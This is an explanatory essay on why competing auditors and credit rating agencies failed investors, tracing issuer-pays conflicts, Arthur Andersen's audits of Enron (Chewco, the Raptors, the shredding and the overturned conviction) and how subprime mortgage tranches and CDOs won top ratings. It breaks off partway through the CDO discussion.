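# Auditors and credit rating agencies: why competing experts failed the public

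## What auditors and rating agencies do, and who pays them

An auditor is an accounting firm that examines a company's financial statements and reports whether they give a fair picture of its finances. A credit rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay its debts and assigns a letter grade. Both are private businesses that act as gatekeepers, experts whose approval a company needs before investors or regulators will trust it. The Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) audit most large listed companies, and three agencies (Moody's, S&P and Fitch) issue most ratings.

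The arrangement caused public anger twice in a decade. In 2001 the energy company Enron collapsed after its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved its accounts. In 2007 and 2008 mortgage bonds with the highest possible ratings lost much of their value. In both cases the experts had competitors, and the company they were judging paid them.

### What each opinion asserts

A company's managers prepare its accounts. The auditor then tests a sample of transactions, confirms balances with banks and customers, and issues a short report. GAO's *Public Accounting Firms* (2003), a study by the investigative office of the US Congress, describes the auditor's role as "attesting to the fairness of the financial information presented by company management". This is a narrower promise than many shareholders think. The auditor offers reasonable assurance, not a guarantee, that the accounts contain no serious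 error or fraud. The auditor gives no view on whether the company is well run or its shares are worth buying.

Shareholders, banks and suppliers rely on the auditor's opinion. They also care who the auditor is. GAO found that market participants often expect a public company to use one of the Big Four, and warned that a smaller company without a Big Four auditor might have to pay more to raise money.

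A credit rating is a forecast of whether a borrower, such as a company or government, will repay its debt. S&P Global Ratings' *Guide to Credit Rating Essentials* (2024) defines its ratings as opinions about a borrower's ability and willingness to meet its obligations in full and on time. The debt is usually a bond, a loan that investors can trade. The grades mainly rank debt by risk, so AA bonds should default less often than BBB bonds. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Updated Investor Bulletin*, a rating doesn't reflect a bond's price or how easily its owner could sell it, and even AAA debt sometimes defaults.

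| S&P and Fitch | Moody's | Class |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | Aaa | Investment grade |
| AA | Aa | Investment grade |
| A | A | Investment grade |
| BBB (down to BBB-minus) | Baa (down to Baa3) | Investment grade: the lowest category |
| BB | Ba | Speculative, or "high yield" |
| B | B | Speculative |
| CCC, CC, C | Caa, Ca, C | Speculative: default near or likely |
| D | No separate grade | In default |

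Agencies split most of these grades into three steps, called notches, such as A-plus, A and A-minus at S&P or A1, A2 and A3 at Moody's. The line between BBB-minus and BB-plus matters most, because many pension funds, insurers and banks have rules that require investment grade, which means BBB-minus or higher. Such rules existed before regulators took an interest in them. *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (Partnoy, 1999), a law review article on the agencies, reproduces a trust deed from the 1920s that let the trustees switch no more than a tenth of the fund into stocks with a Moody's grade below Ba.

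### Why outsiders cannot easily check

Investors see the accounts and an audit report of a page or two in nearly standard wording, but not the invoices, contracts or auditor's working papers. A careless audit of honest accounts produces the same report as a careful one, and usually nobody learns which it was unless the company fails. Specialists are not much better at judging audit quality. When GAO reviewed the research and consulted accounting experts, it found mixed views on whether quality had changed.

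Ratings are hard to check for a different reason. The forecast is public and the outcome eventually becomes known, but a bond with a 1% chance of default and one with a 10% chance will probably both pay in full. A single bond's outcome is therefore weak evidence about its grade, and seeing a pattern takes many bonds over many years. Partnoy cites a 1958 study by W. Braddock Hickman of bonds from 1900 to 1943, which put the default rate at 10% for Moody's top grade, Aaa, and above 40% for Ba. The ranking held up, although Aaa bonds were riskier than an investor who took the grade to mean "safe" would have expected.

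Rating agencies also have no agreed standard for their ratings. The SEC points out that some estimate only the chance of default while others also consider how much investors would lose, and that agencies' forecasts cover different periods. Corporate bonds have historically defaulted more often than municipal bonds with the same rating. The law bars the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them, so it does not assess the quality of the ratings either.

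An investor could compare the agencies' grades to see which agency was more generous, but could not tell from them whether that agency was wrong. Partnoy reprints a count of 363 bonds that four agencies covered in July 1929. Fitch was the most generous, giving its top grade to 147 of them, while Moody's gave its top grade to 97, Standard Statistics to 78 and Poor's to 68. Agreement among the agencies was no safer a guide. In 1929 all four gave their highest grade to a bond of the Chicago, Rock Island & Pacific railroad that was in default by 1934.

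### Ratings: from subscribers to issuers

John Moody, a Wall Street analyst, published the first bond ratings in 1909 in a book called *Analysis of Railroad Investments*. He sold it to investors, an arrangement known as investor-pays because those who buy or hold bonds pay for the rating. His colleagues thought him foolish. Partnoy recounts that one Wall Street veteran told Moody to trade on what he knew and not to be a philanthropist.

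Investors responded to Moody's grades even though no law gave them any force and they mostly reflected public information. In *The Value of Ratings*, Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2023) found that when Moody graded a bond lower than its market price implied, the bond's yield (the return that buyers demand) rose. This is good evidence that investors can value a rating without regulators' backing.

Competitors soon followed, with Poor's in 1916, Standard Statistics in 1922 and Fitch in 1924. Poor's and Standard merged in 1941 to form S&P. During the 1920s, according to Partnoy, the agencies earned all their income from subscriptions, and investors would write in to dispute a rating. Many borrowers resented being rated. Some tried to buy better ratings, and one bank reportedly offered Moody's stock options in return for one. Borrowers were therefore already pressing for favourable ratings when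 they paid no fees, but an agency could refuse them without losing a customer.

That changed in the 1970s, when Moody's and S&P began charging issuers, the companies and governments that sell bonds, for ratings. Moody's adopted this arrangement, called issuer-pays, in 1970 and S&P followed in 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) used the gap to compare the two agencies' grades in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*

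Historians of the industry offer several reasons for the switch. One is that photocopying became cheap in the 1960s, which let investors copy a friend's manual instead of buying their own. Smith and Walter (2001), in *Rating Agencies*, observed that nobody can be made to pay for a rating once it is public, and concluded that no model except charging issuers seemed feasible for public ratings. Cole and Cooley (2023), in *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies*, found in a theoretical model that charging investors is efficient if the agency can stop people using ratings they have not paid for, but otherwise yields too little information. Photocopying made the old model harder to run, but some firms kept using it. Smith and Walter noted that A.M. Best, which rates insurers, and KMV, a credit-scoring firm, still sold their ratings by subscription, though clients could pass them on.

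Another reason is the failure of the Penn Central railroad in 1970, which left holders of its short-term debt unpaid. Lenders wanted reassurance, and borrowers became more willing to pay for a rating. The last reason is regulation. Since the 1930s, bank regulators had used published ratings to limit which bonds banks could hold, and in 1975 the SEC began writing ratings from approved agencies into its rules. It called these agencies nationally recognized statistical rating organizations, or NRSROs. A borrower that needs a rating to reach regulated buyers will pay for one whether or not it contains new information. Partnoy calls the value of this access a regulatory licence. The SEC's rules came after both agencies had started charging issuers, so they cannot have caused the switch, but they help explain why issuers kept paying.

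The investor-pays model also had conflicts of interest. The SEC notes that subscribers may want high or low ratings depending on their holdings. For example, a fund that owns a bond would like it upgraded, while a fund hoping to buy it cheaply would not. Still, subscribers with different holdings want different ratings, while nearly all issuers want high ones.

### Audits: the company paid from the start

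Auditing had no comparable period in which investors paid. In the early twentieth century, American companies sometimes ordered audits for their own information, and accountants believed they served the company. *A Reexamination of the Development of the Accounting Profession* (Sriram, 1997) quotes a speaker at the 1904 World Congress of Accountants as saying that the auditor's duty was to the company and not to its stockholders. As late as April 1933, the firm Seidman and Seidman wrote that audits were not for the stockholders' benefit.

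The next month, Congress passed the Securities Act, which required companies selling new securities to the public to file accounts certified by an independent accountant. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the SEC and extended regular disclosure to companies whose shares trade on an exchange. Audits were now supposed to protect investors, but companies still chose and paid their auditors. The two laws also guaranteed accountants a great deal of work. *I ask the profession to stand still* (Doron, 2011) describes how, between 1927 and 1962, accountants went from being an insular and divided group, unsure what society wanted from them, to a profession eager to expand.

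For decades the profession limited competition among its members. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which had about 74,000 members in 1972, forbade them to bid against one another for work. Its ethics code stated that "Competitive bidding for public accounting services is not in the public interest". The Department of Justice (1972) brought an antitrust suit on June 1 of that year, charging that the rule had eliminated price competition. The AICPA settled without admitting anything. Five weeks later the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, in its *Final Judgment* (1972), declared the rule void and gave the AICPA 60 days to delete it.

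The government's complaint was based on harm to "customers", meaning those who bought accounting services. On that view, the customer of an audit is the company. A lower price is good for the company, but a shareholder who relies on the audit may prefer a more expensive and more stubborn auditor. The department's announcement of the suit did not mention shareholders.

The AICPA next lifted its ban on advertising. According to *Ibanez ruling set precedent for right of CPAs to advertise dual credentials* (2014), an article by the AICPA's lawyers in the Journal of Accountancy, the ban existed because accountants thought advertising undignified and feared it would confuse the public about their independence. In 1977 the Supreme Court struck down Arizona's ban on advertising by lawyers. An AICPA task force (1977) then concluded that the restriction no longer helped the profession's credibility,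 and from 1978 members could advertise as long as they did not mislead.

Many accountants came to regret the forced repeal of the profession's bans on bidding and uninvited solicitation. At the AICPA's annual meeting in 1980, its outgoing chairman complained that members were preoccupied with the bottom line. *How the U.S. Accounting Profession Got Where It Is Today* (Zeff, 2003) counts the repeal among the events that eroded professional values. *Could Accounting Have Saved itself from the Antitrust Laws?* (Doron) reports that many observers see the investigations as a profound misapplication of antitrust law. They may be right, but accountants had an obvious interest in avoiding price competition. Their firms were also growing fast and moving into consulting in the same years, which makes the effect of the repeal hard to isolate.

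### Why people expected reputation and rivalry to work

The conflict of interest was well known, but the usual answer was that an expert's good name is worth far more than any one client's fee. Adam Smith argued in a lecture of 1763 that a merchant who makes twenty contracts a day would lose too much by looking like a cheat. Partnoy does not think the argument holds for modern rating agencies, but he sets out what it requires. The expert must have a reputation at stake, it must stand to lose more from a false certificate than it could gain, and its work must supply costly information that buyers lack.

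The second condition can be written as an inequality. Suppose a lenient opinion earns the expert a gain *g*, is exposed with probability *p*, and, if exposed, loses the expert future business worth *L*. Honesty is more profitable as long as *p* × *L* is greater than *g*.

The figures Smith and Walter collected on Moody's suggest a comfortable margin. The company had revenues of $564 million in 1999, close to 90% of it from ratings, and rated the debt of about 5,000 corporate issuers along with many public bodies. An average issuer therefore brought in at most about $100,000 a year. The stock market valued Moody's at around $4 billion in 2000. If a scandal wiped out 1% of that, the loss would equal a year's fees from 400 average issuers, so shading a rating to keep one such client would lose money on average even if the chance of exposure were only one in 300. Using the average makes the argument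 look stronger than it is, though. Moody's gave volume discounts to frequent issuers, and a client with dozens of bonds to sell has a much larger *g*.

Competition was supposed to strengthen the check. Investors and journalists could compare one agency's grades with another's, which raises *p*. They could also switch to an agency they trusted more, which raises *L*, and new firms could replace an agency that had lost its reputation. Smith and Walter, writing less than ten months before Enron's bankruptcy, thought the temptation to offer better ratings to win business was "totally out of proportion" to the damage it would do. Yet they also reported that issuers, who could compare agencies too, were known to shop around for the best ratings and could cancel a request after learning what the grade would be. They warned that growing competition exposed the market leaders to temptation.

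### Three explanations of the failure

One explanation is that clients reward leniency. A company chooses and pays its own auditor or rating agency, so a strict firm loses business to a more lenient one, and competition lowers standards. Investors might value strictness, but they don't choose the firm.

A second school blames too little competition. There were only a few firms, and rules that required an audit or a rating guaranteed them business however poor their work. On this view, they grew careless because issuers and investors could not do without them.

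Defenders of the older argument reply that reputation and legal liability usually keep experts honest but were weakened for a time, perhaps because courts and legislators had made experts harder to sue, or because a boom had made one line of business profitable enough to outweigh the risk to the firm's reputation. On this view, restoring the penalties would be enough, without rebuilding the market.

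These accounts disagree about whether more competition helps. If clients reward leniency, a new competitor should lower standards wherever the client chooses the expert. If legal protection let the incumbents do careless work, a new competitor should raise them. The accounts also disagree about whether it matters who pays. Having investors pay instead of issuers should change the experts' opinions a good deal if the first explanation is right, but much less if the cause was legal privilege or a lapse of liability. A third disagreement is over whether experts are punished for losing their reputation, and by whom. The defenders' account depends on clients leaving an expert that has been caught out, even if they benefited from its leniency.

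## Arthur Andersen and Enron

Enron began as a gas pipeline company in Houston and grew into the world's biggest energy trader. Its revenues reached $100 billion in 2000, and it ranked as the seventh-largest public company in the United States. Arthur Andersen, then one of five giant accounting firms, audited its accounts and approved them every year. Enron filed for bankruptcy on December 2, 2001. Within nine months, Andersen had stopped auditing public companies.

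Much of the accounting that Andersen approved served to protect Enron's credit rating. Enron needed large lines of credit to settle its energy contracts each day, and it could borrow cheaply only with an investment-grade rating. Its power plants and other big projects made that rating harder to keep because they carried heavy debt and earned little in their first years. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), Enron tried to raise its cash flow, lower its debt and smooth its earnings to fit the criteria that Moody's and S&P used. It did this partly by selling assets to affiliates that it had helped set up but left out of its own accounts. In October 2000, managers told the directors that such affiliates held about $27 billion of Enron's $60 billion of assets.

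### Chewco: debt left off the accounts

Many of these affiliates were special purpose entities, meaning companies or partnerships with one narrow task. A company normally has to include any business it controls in its own accounts, including that business's debts. It could leave out a special purpose entity if an independent investor controlled the entity and put in at least 3% of its capital. That 3% had to stay at risk for as long as the deal lasted. The test was lenient because lenders could supply the other 97%. The SEC's staff regarded 3% as a minimum that might not always be enough.

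Enron failed even this test with a partnership called Chewco. After the scandal broke, Enron's board set up a committee to investigate, led by William Powers, the dean of the University of Texas law school. In *Report of Investigation*, Powers, Troubh and Winokur (2002) reconstructed the deal from Enron's records.

In 1993 Enron and CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, formed an investment partnership named JEDI. Enron contributed $250 million of its own stock and CalPERS $250 million in cash. They controlled JEDI jointly, so Enron could report its share of the profits without showing JEDI's debt. In 1997 Enron wanted CalPERS to leave JEDI and join a larger partnership. If Enron itself bought out CalPERS's stake for $383 million, it would have to report JEDI's debt on its balance sheet. Andrew Fastow, who ran Enron's finance group and later became its chief financial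 officer, arranged for a subordinate, Michael Kopper, to run a separate buyer, which they named Chewco after the *Star Wars* character Chewbacca.

Chewco's money came from three places:

- Barclays Bank lent $240 million, which Enron guaranteed.
- JEDI itself advanced $132 million.
- Chewco's partners supplied $11.5 million in equity, almost exactly 3% of the total.

The problem was the last item. Kopper put in about $125,000 of it. Enron and Kopper found no outside investors for the remaining $11.4 million, so Barclays supplied that too, as loans to two shell companies that passed the money on to Chewco. The loans were labeled "certificates" and the interest "yield" in the paperwork, which let Barclays treat the money as a loan while Enron and Chewco treated it as equity. Powers and colleagues noted that this was not unusual at the time. But Barclays wanted security, so on December 30, 1997,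 JEDI wired $6.6 million in cash into reserve accounts that the bank could draw on if the shell companies failed to repay.

Money that a lender has secured with cash is not at risk. Even if the Barclays loans counted as equity and Kopper counted as an outsider, only about $4.9 million, or 1.3% of Chewco's capital, was at risk. Enron should therefore have included both Chewco and JEDI in its accounts from the start, but it left them out until 2001.

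JEDI also held 12 million Enron shares. When they rose, Enron counted part of the gain as its own income, although accounting rules generally forbid a company to book profits on its own stock. Enron and Andersen had apparently worked out the formula together in 1996. In the first quarter of 2000, Enron recorded $126 million this way. When the shares fell in early 2001, Enron left its $90 million portion of the loss out of its results. Its accountants told the investigators that they had done so after discussions with Andersen.

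In November 2001 Enron corrected its accounts back to 1997. The table shows the effect, in millions of dollars.

| Year | Net income first reported | Reduction | Part of reduction due to Chewco | Debt added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 105 | 28 | 28 | 711 |
| 1998 | 703 | 133 | 133 | 561 |
| 1999 | 893 | 248 | 153 | 685 |
| 2000 | 979 | 99 | 91 | 628 |

Over the four years Enron had overstated its profits by $508 million, almost a fifth of what it had reported. All the added debt and part of the lost profit came from Chewco and JEDI. The debt figures are balances for each year, so they should not be added together. The rest of the lost profit came from a 1999 deal with another of Fastow's partnerships, which also failed the 3% test. Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, admitted to Congress that his firm had been wrong about that deal.

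### The Raptors: losses left off the accounts

The restatement was only part of the damage. In 1999 Enron's board had waived the company's code of conduct so that Fastow, by then chief financial officer, could run two partnerships, LJM1 and LJM2, that did business with Enron. In 2000 Enron used LJM2 to set up four special purpose entities, the Raptors, to "hedge" Enron's investments in other companies.

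In a real hedge, an outsider accepts a risk for a fee. Suppose Enron owned shares worth $100 million and they fell to $60 million. The outsider would pay Enron $40 million, and Enron could fairly report no loss. A Raptor made the same promise but had almost nothing of its own to pay with. LJM2 put $30 million into each Raptor, enough for Andersen to agree that it had independent equity, and received about $40 million back within six months. The Raptor's remaining assets were mostly Enron stock and contracts for Enron stock, all supplied by Enron, so any payment to Enron would have come mostly from Enron's own shares.

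Enron's directors had good reason to know this. When managers presented the first Raptor at the May 2000 meeting, the corporate secretary wrote, "Does not transfer economic risk but transfers P&L volatility." The note meant that Enron kept the risk and only its reported profits became steadier.

The arrangement could work on paper as long as Enron's share price did not fall. But the shares fell at the same time as the investments, and by early 2001 two of the Raptors could not cover what they owed. Enron avoided a charge of more than $500 million by giving the Raptors about $800 million more in contracts for its own stock. In testimony printed in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 107-773*, Powers said Enron had overstated its earnings by more than $1 billion in total between mid-2000 and September 2001. More than 70% of the earnings Enron reported for those 15 months were not real.

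Andersen advised on the Raptors at every stage and charged about $1.3 million for the advice. In September 2001 it changed its mind about the accounting. Enron closed the Raptors, and on October 16 it announced an after-tax loss of $544 million on them and a $1.2 billion cut in shareholders' equity, the value left for shareholders after debts. The equity cut mainly corrected an accounting method that Andersen had earlier supported.

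### What Enron hid from its auditor

Andersen had a reasonable defence over Chewco. Berardino testified in December 2001 that the firm knew $11.4 million had come from "a large international financial institution" and accepted it as equity, but did not know about the cash securing the loans. If so, Enron hid the most important fact about the deal responsible for about four fifths of the restated profit.

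Powers and colleagues could neither confirm nor disprove this. Andersen's working papers recorded the $16.6 million payment from JEDI to Chewco that included the $6.6 million, and its staff had traced the cash in JEDI's records. A more suspicious auditor might have asked where the money went next. But Enron's staff seem to have kept things from Andersen on other occasions. When Enron bought out Chewco in 2001, the contract described a $5.7 million payment only as "breakage costs", and the investigators found some evidence that Enron chose the vague label to make Andersen less likely to notice the payment.

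Andersen also attacked the inquiry. Andrews (2002), in *Andersen Statement, 2 February 2002*, dismissed the findings as a self-review that shifted blame away from Enron's leaders. The complaint had some basis, since Herbert Winokur, one of the committee's three members, had chaired the Enron board's finance committee, though he took no part in the passages judging the board. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Internal Report Cites Extensive Abuse at Enron*, an Andersen spokesman said the committee had rebuffed the firm's offers of information. That is hard to reconcile with the account of Powers and colleagues, who wrote that Andersen had declined to discuss Chewco with them.

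C. E. Andrews, the Andersen partner who issued the statement, argued that bad business decisions brought Enron down. This is partly true, since Enron's broadband business and foreign power plants would have lost money under any accounting. But shareholders pay for an audit to see such losses in time to sell or replace the managers. Enron's secrecy also doesn't excuse Andersen over the Raptors, because the firm helped design them.

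### What the partners knew, and what Enron paid

Andersen's staff disliked much of what they approved. In May 1999 Benjamin Neuhausen, a member of the firm's Professional Standards Group, wrote that a venture run by Enron's own finance chief was "terrible from a business point of view". David Duncan, the partner in charge of the Enron audit, replied that he agreed, and he insisted that Enron's chief executive and board approve the venture. They did so after little discussion.

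Duncan had already given the board's audit committee a warning of sorts at a meeting in London in February 1999, when he took the directors through a list of accounting practices that Andersen rated as high risk. He had written on his own copy, "Obviously, we are on board with all of these, but many push limits". The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that Andersen gave similar briefings once or twice a year until 2001. No director objected or asked another firm for a second opinion. But Robert Jaedicke, the audit committee's chairman, testified that when directors asked Andersen how it felt about the deals, it usually said it was comfortable with them.

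Internally, Andersen placed Enron in its "Maximum" risk category in both 1999 and 2000, and the partners who signed the assessment listed "Form over substance transactions" among their reasons. On February 5, 2001, fourteen senior partners met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. They discussed Fastow's conflict of interest, the size of the LJM deals, and Enron's habit of booking expected future profits on its contracts, which at least one of them called "intelligent gambling". According to an e-mail summarising the meeting, they also discussed the possibility that fees would reach $100 million a year, which did not trouble them as long as the nature of the work was acceptable. They decided to keep the client. A week later Duncan told Enron's audit committee that Andersen had checked the disclosures about Fastow's partnerships and would approve the accounts without reservation.

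Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, of which about $25 million was for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other non-audit services. Andersen also did much of Enron's internal auditing, the checks that a company normally runs on itself. Enron called the package "an integrated audit", and Jaedicke thought it an advantage to have Andersen involved in complex deals from the beginning. That involvement also meant that Andersen's auditors were judging structures the firm had been paid to help build.

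Berardino thought the fees proved nothing. CFO magazine quoted him as saying that Andersen was a $10 billion organisation and that Enron brought in "a fraction of 1 percent of our fees". He was right about the fraction, since $52 million is about half of one percent of $10 billion. By the reputation argument, Andersen should have refused to sign Enron's accounts because the fees were so small compared with the business it was risking, but it signed them and then lost the whole business.

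One plausible reason is that the people making the decision had more to gain than the firm did. Duncan had led the Enron team since 1997, and Stephen Goddard, who ran the Houston office, had led it before him. Their careers depended on Enron far more than the firm did, while most of the harm from a scandal would fall on partners in other cities who had never met the client. They may also have thought they would never be caught. Partners from outside Duncan's team reached the same conclusion at the February meeting, which suggests there was another reason as well. They trusted that the firm had the right people and procedures to manage the risk.

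### The auditor who objected

As a safeguard, Andersen had a Professional Standards Group that advised audit teams on difficult accounting questions. One of its members, Carl Bass, persistently criticized Enron's accounting. The Los Angeles Times' *Auditor Complained About Enron in 1999* describes e-mails in which he questioned the partnerships, the Raptors and a video-on-demand venture with the rental chain Blockbuster. Enron wanted to report a $50 million gain on the Blockbuster deal.

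The safeguard failed because the audit team could ignore it. When Enron wanted to use the healthier Raptors to cover the losses of the failing ones, Bass and his colleague John Stewart advised that the entities still had to be assessed separately. Neuhausen later testified that Duncan's team disregarded the advice, Fox News reported. Bass also disagreed with the method the team approved instead.

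Enron then complained about Bass. An Andersen executive wrote in a note that Congress later released and Fox News quoted: "Client sees need to replace Carl". Andersen took him off Enron matters in March 2001. Bass testified that he had already lost his role auditing an Enron subsidiary in 1999 because the company found him "too rule-oriented".

The Texas accountancy board later revoked the licences of Bass and Thomas Bauer, another partner on the Enron work, after finding that their audits had broken professional standards. This complicates the newspaper portrayal of Bass as a lone hero. Both men fought the decision, and the dispute was still running nearly a decade after the collapse, according to the Associated Press' *Accountants, Texas Board Still at Odds Over Enron*.

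Bass's removal is the clearest evidence in the case that a client could punish an auditor for being strict. It is weaker evidence about competition between firms, because Enron got a more accommodating auditor by asking Andersen for different staff and did not have to move to a rival. Everyone may still have had in mind that Andersen could lose the account. Jaedicke came close to admitting this when a senator asked whether auditors ever confess to being too close to management, and he replied that they "would not last very long if they did that".

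### Why no other expert corrected the record

Four other giant accounting firms had the expertise to spot what was wrong with Chewco and the Raptors, but like outside investors, they saw only Enron's published accounts. The note on Fastow's partnerships in the accounts for 2000 was about a page long, and the Senate investigators found it nearly unintelligible. Rival firms also had little reason to look, since nobody would pay them for an opinion on another firm's client and a public accusation would have been awkward coming from a competitor.

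The big firms inspected one another's procedures every three years, under a scheme run by the profession. Deloitte reviewed Andersen in 2001 and published a favourable report in January 2002, a month after Enron's bankruptcy. Yet Deloitte also advised the Powers committee, and with its help the committee worked out in only about three months how Chewco and the Raptors had broken the rules, even though the committee could not compel testimony and saw only some of Andersen's papers. Others outside Andersen evidently had the skill to find the problem, but until then no client had wanted a rival firm to look for it.

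Companies could share confidential information with the rating agencies that investors did not see, and Enron courted the agencies constantly because it needed their approval. Moody's, S&P and Fitch still kept Enron at investment grade until November 28, 2001, four days before it went bankrupt. By then its shares had fallen from about $80 at the start of the year to around $4.

The agencies' analysts told senators in March 2002 that Enron had misled them. They had relied on accounts that Andersen had approved, and checking those accounts was not their job. An error that got past the auditor went straight into the rating, so having several experts was much less of a safeguard in this case than their number suggests. Still, the agencies could have pressed harder. Enron's filings disclosed, though they explained it badly, that the company was trading with partnerships run by one of its senior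 officers. In March 2001 a *Fortune* writer with no access to confidential information had questioned how Enron made its money.

The agencies also delayed in November because some of Enron's financing agreements let lenders demand repayment or more security if its rating fell below investment grade, so a downgrade would itself help cause Enron to fail. Dynegy, a smaller competitor, had agreed to buy Enron, and the agencies argued that they could keep the rating while that rescue looked likely. On November 28 they cut the rating and Dynegy withdrew. The bad accounts and the fear of causing a collapse probably delayed the agencies more than the fees Enron paid for its ratings.

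### The shredding

Andersen fell because of how its staff handled their files. The firm's policy was to keep the papers that supported an audit and discard drafts, notes and other inessential records. On October 12, 2001, as Enron's problems were reaching a crisis, Andersen lawyer Nancy Temple sent an e-mail suggesting a reminder of the policy. Enron announced its losses on October 16. The SEC began asking questions the next day, and Enron made the inquiry public on October 22.

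On October 23 Duncan called an urgent meeting of his managers about complying with the policy. Staff then shredded paper and deleted computer files for more than two weeks. They stopped only after November 9, when Temple left Duncan a message telling him to preserve everything. By then the SEC had sent Andersen a subpoena.

Andersen itself reported the destruction to Congress and the Justice Department in January 2002 and fired Duncan. Enron's board dismissed the firm on January 17. Enron's chairman, Kenneth Lay, said in a statement that the company had until then been willing to give its auditor "the benefit of the doubt", according to Accountancy Age's *Enron board gives Andersen the sack* (2002).

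At the hearing recorded in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Destruction of Enron-Related Documents by Andersen Personnel* (2002), the chairman, James Greenwood, said that scores of people had taken part in the shredding and that his investigators had not found one who objected. Temple said she had wanted the team to document its main conclusions properly. Greenwood saw no reason yet to doubt her intentions, but he thought anyone reading her reminders would also have taken them as an instruction to destroy the rest of the documents.

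### The conviction and its reversal

In March 2002 the Justice Department charged the whole firm with obstruction of justice. Duncan pleaded guilty and testified against the firm. In June a jury in Houston convicted Andersen after ten days of deliberation. Several jurors said afterwards that they had based the verdict on another of Temple's e-mails, not on the shredding. In it, she advised Duncan to remove from a memo the suggestion that Andersen thought Enron's announcement of its losses was misleading.

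SEC rules barred a convicted firm from auditing public companies, and Andersen gave up that work by the end of August. It had employed about 85,000 people worldwide, most of whom had never worked on Enron. Its partners and clients moved mainly to the four remaining giant firms. Congress had meanwhile passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which restricted the consulting that auditors could sell to the companies they audited.

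In May 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction. The law made it a crime to "corruptly" persuade someone to withhold or destroy documents, and the justices held that this required people to know they were doing wrong. The trial judge had told the jury that it could convict even if Andersen honestly believed its conduct was lawful. She also had not required the jury to link the destruction to any particular official proceeding that Andersen had in mind. The court noted that companies commonly have policies for disposing of documents, partly to keep them out of other people's hands, and that telling employees to follow such a policy is not ordinarily a crime. Prosecutors decided not to try the firm again, and Duncan withdrew his guilty plea.

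Critics of the prosecution say that the government destroyed a firm over the acts of a few people, on a legal theory that turned out to be wrong, and that the reversal came three years too late to save anyone's job. They have a strong case on the punishment. Prosecutors could have charged the individuals responsible, and a fine with outside supervision would have spared thousands of employees who had done nothing wrong. The government replied that Andersen had been in trouble before. As recently as June 2001, it had paid a $7 million penalty to the SEC over its audits of Waste Management, a rubbish-collection company that had inflated its profits, and had accepted a court order not to break the securities laws again.

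The reversal did not clear Andersen's audits, because the trial was not about them. Clients' loss of trust in the firm also does not fully explain its collapse. Some important clients left before the indictment, but once prosecutors had charged the firm, even clients who were happy with Andersen had to find another auditor, because a conviction would leave Andersen unable to sign their accounts.

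## How mortgage securities got top ratings before 2008

Six years after Enron's collapse, which was mainly one audit firm's failure over one client, all three big rating agencies failed at once over thousands of bonds. American home loans backed these bonds, and many of the loans were subprime, that is, made to borrowers with weak credit records. Frank Raiter, who ran S&P's mortgage ratings until 2005, told Congress in October 2008 that annual subprime lending had grown from $35 billion in 1995 to $807 billion in 2005. His testimony is in *Credit Rating Agencies and the Financial Crisis* (2009), the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's record of the hearing.

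Lenders could expand quickly because they did not have to keep the mortgages they made. They sold them to investment banks, which turned them into bonds for pension funds, insurers and other banks. Many of these buyers could hold only highly rated bonds, so the investment banks needed high ratings from the agencies for nearly all the bonds they sold.

### Cutting a pool of mortgages into slices

Turning loans into bonds is called securitization. Suppose a bank buys home loans worth $100 million, pools them, and sells bonds that entitle their holders to the borrowers' payments. If all the bondholders shared losses equally, every bond would be about as risky as the average loan. The bank instead divides the bonds into groups called tranches, which bear losses in a fixed order. It sells $80 million of bonds as a senior tranche and $20 million as junior tranches. The junior tranches absorb the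 first $20 million of losses, and the senior holders lose money only if losses exceed that amount.

That $20 million protects the senior tranche. If a tenth of the borrowers default and the lender recovers half of each loan by selling the house, the pool loses $5 million and the junior holders bear all of it. More than 40% of the borrowers would have to default before the senior holders lost anything. Moody's chief executive, Raymond McDaniel, testified that in a pool of 1,000 subprime loans from 2006, about 500 could default and the AAA holders would still be paid in full. A top rating on a bond backed by risky loans was therefore not absurd in itself.

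The agency had to decide how much protection was enough. If one agency asks for $20 million and a rival accepts $18 million, the bank can sell $82 million of AAA bonds from the same loans instead of $80 million. Buyers of AAA bonds accept less interest than buyers of junior bonds. If the gap is two percentage points, the extra $2 million saves the bank $40,000 a year in interest, or $400,000 on a pool of $1 billion.

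| Loss on the pool | Senior loss with $20 million of protection | Senior loss with $18 million of protection |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | None | None |
| $20 million | None | $2 million |
| $25 million | $5 million (6.3% of the tranche) | $7 million (8.5% of the tranche) |

Investors would see the same AAA rating in both cases. They would also see the same result as long as house prices rose, because neither senior tranche would lose money.

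### When house prices fall everywhere at once

Pooling loans works well when borrowers default for separate reasons, such as illness or divorce. If each of 1,000 borrowers independently has a 10% chance of default, about 100 will default. Even 200 defaults would be practically impossible, and it would take 400 to use up the protection.

A fall in house prices can make many borrowers default at once. A borrower who falls behind can usually sell the house or refinance, but only if the house is worth more than the debt. When prices fall across the country, many borrowers lose these options at the same time.

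Suppose there is a 95% chance of a normal market, in which 8% of borrowers default, and a 5% chance of a national slump, in which 48% do. The average default rate is still 10%, but in the slump the pool loses $24 million and the senior holders lose $4 million, or 5% of their money. A 5% chance of losing 5% is an expected loss of 0.25%. Investments with AAA ratings had historically had an expected loss below 0.05%, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2010), a collection of hearing exhibits. The senior tranche's expected loss is therefore at least five times what its AAA rating implies, and an agency with data only from normal years could not detect the difference.

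### Repackaging the lower slices

The junior tranches paid more interest but were harder to sell. Banks bought junior tranches from many pools, combined them into a collateralized debt obligation, or CDO, and cut it into new tranches. A CDO might hold BBB tranches from 100 mortgage pools, and most of its own bonds could still be rated AAA.

Suppose a BBB tranche bears its pool's losses between $8 million and $12 million. The tranche is safe in the normal market above, where the pool loses $4 million, but worthless in the slump, where the pool loses $24 million. If a CDO holds 100 of these tranches and its top 80% is rated AAA, the AAA holders lose money only if more than 20 of the 100 fail.

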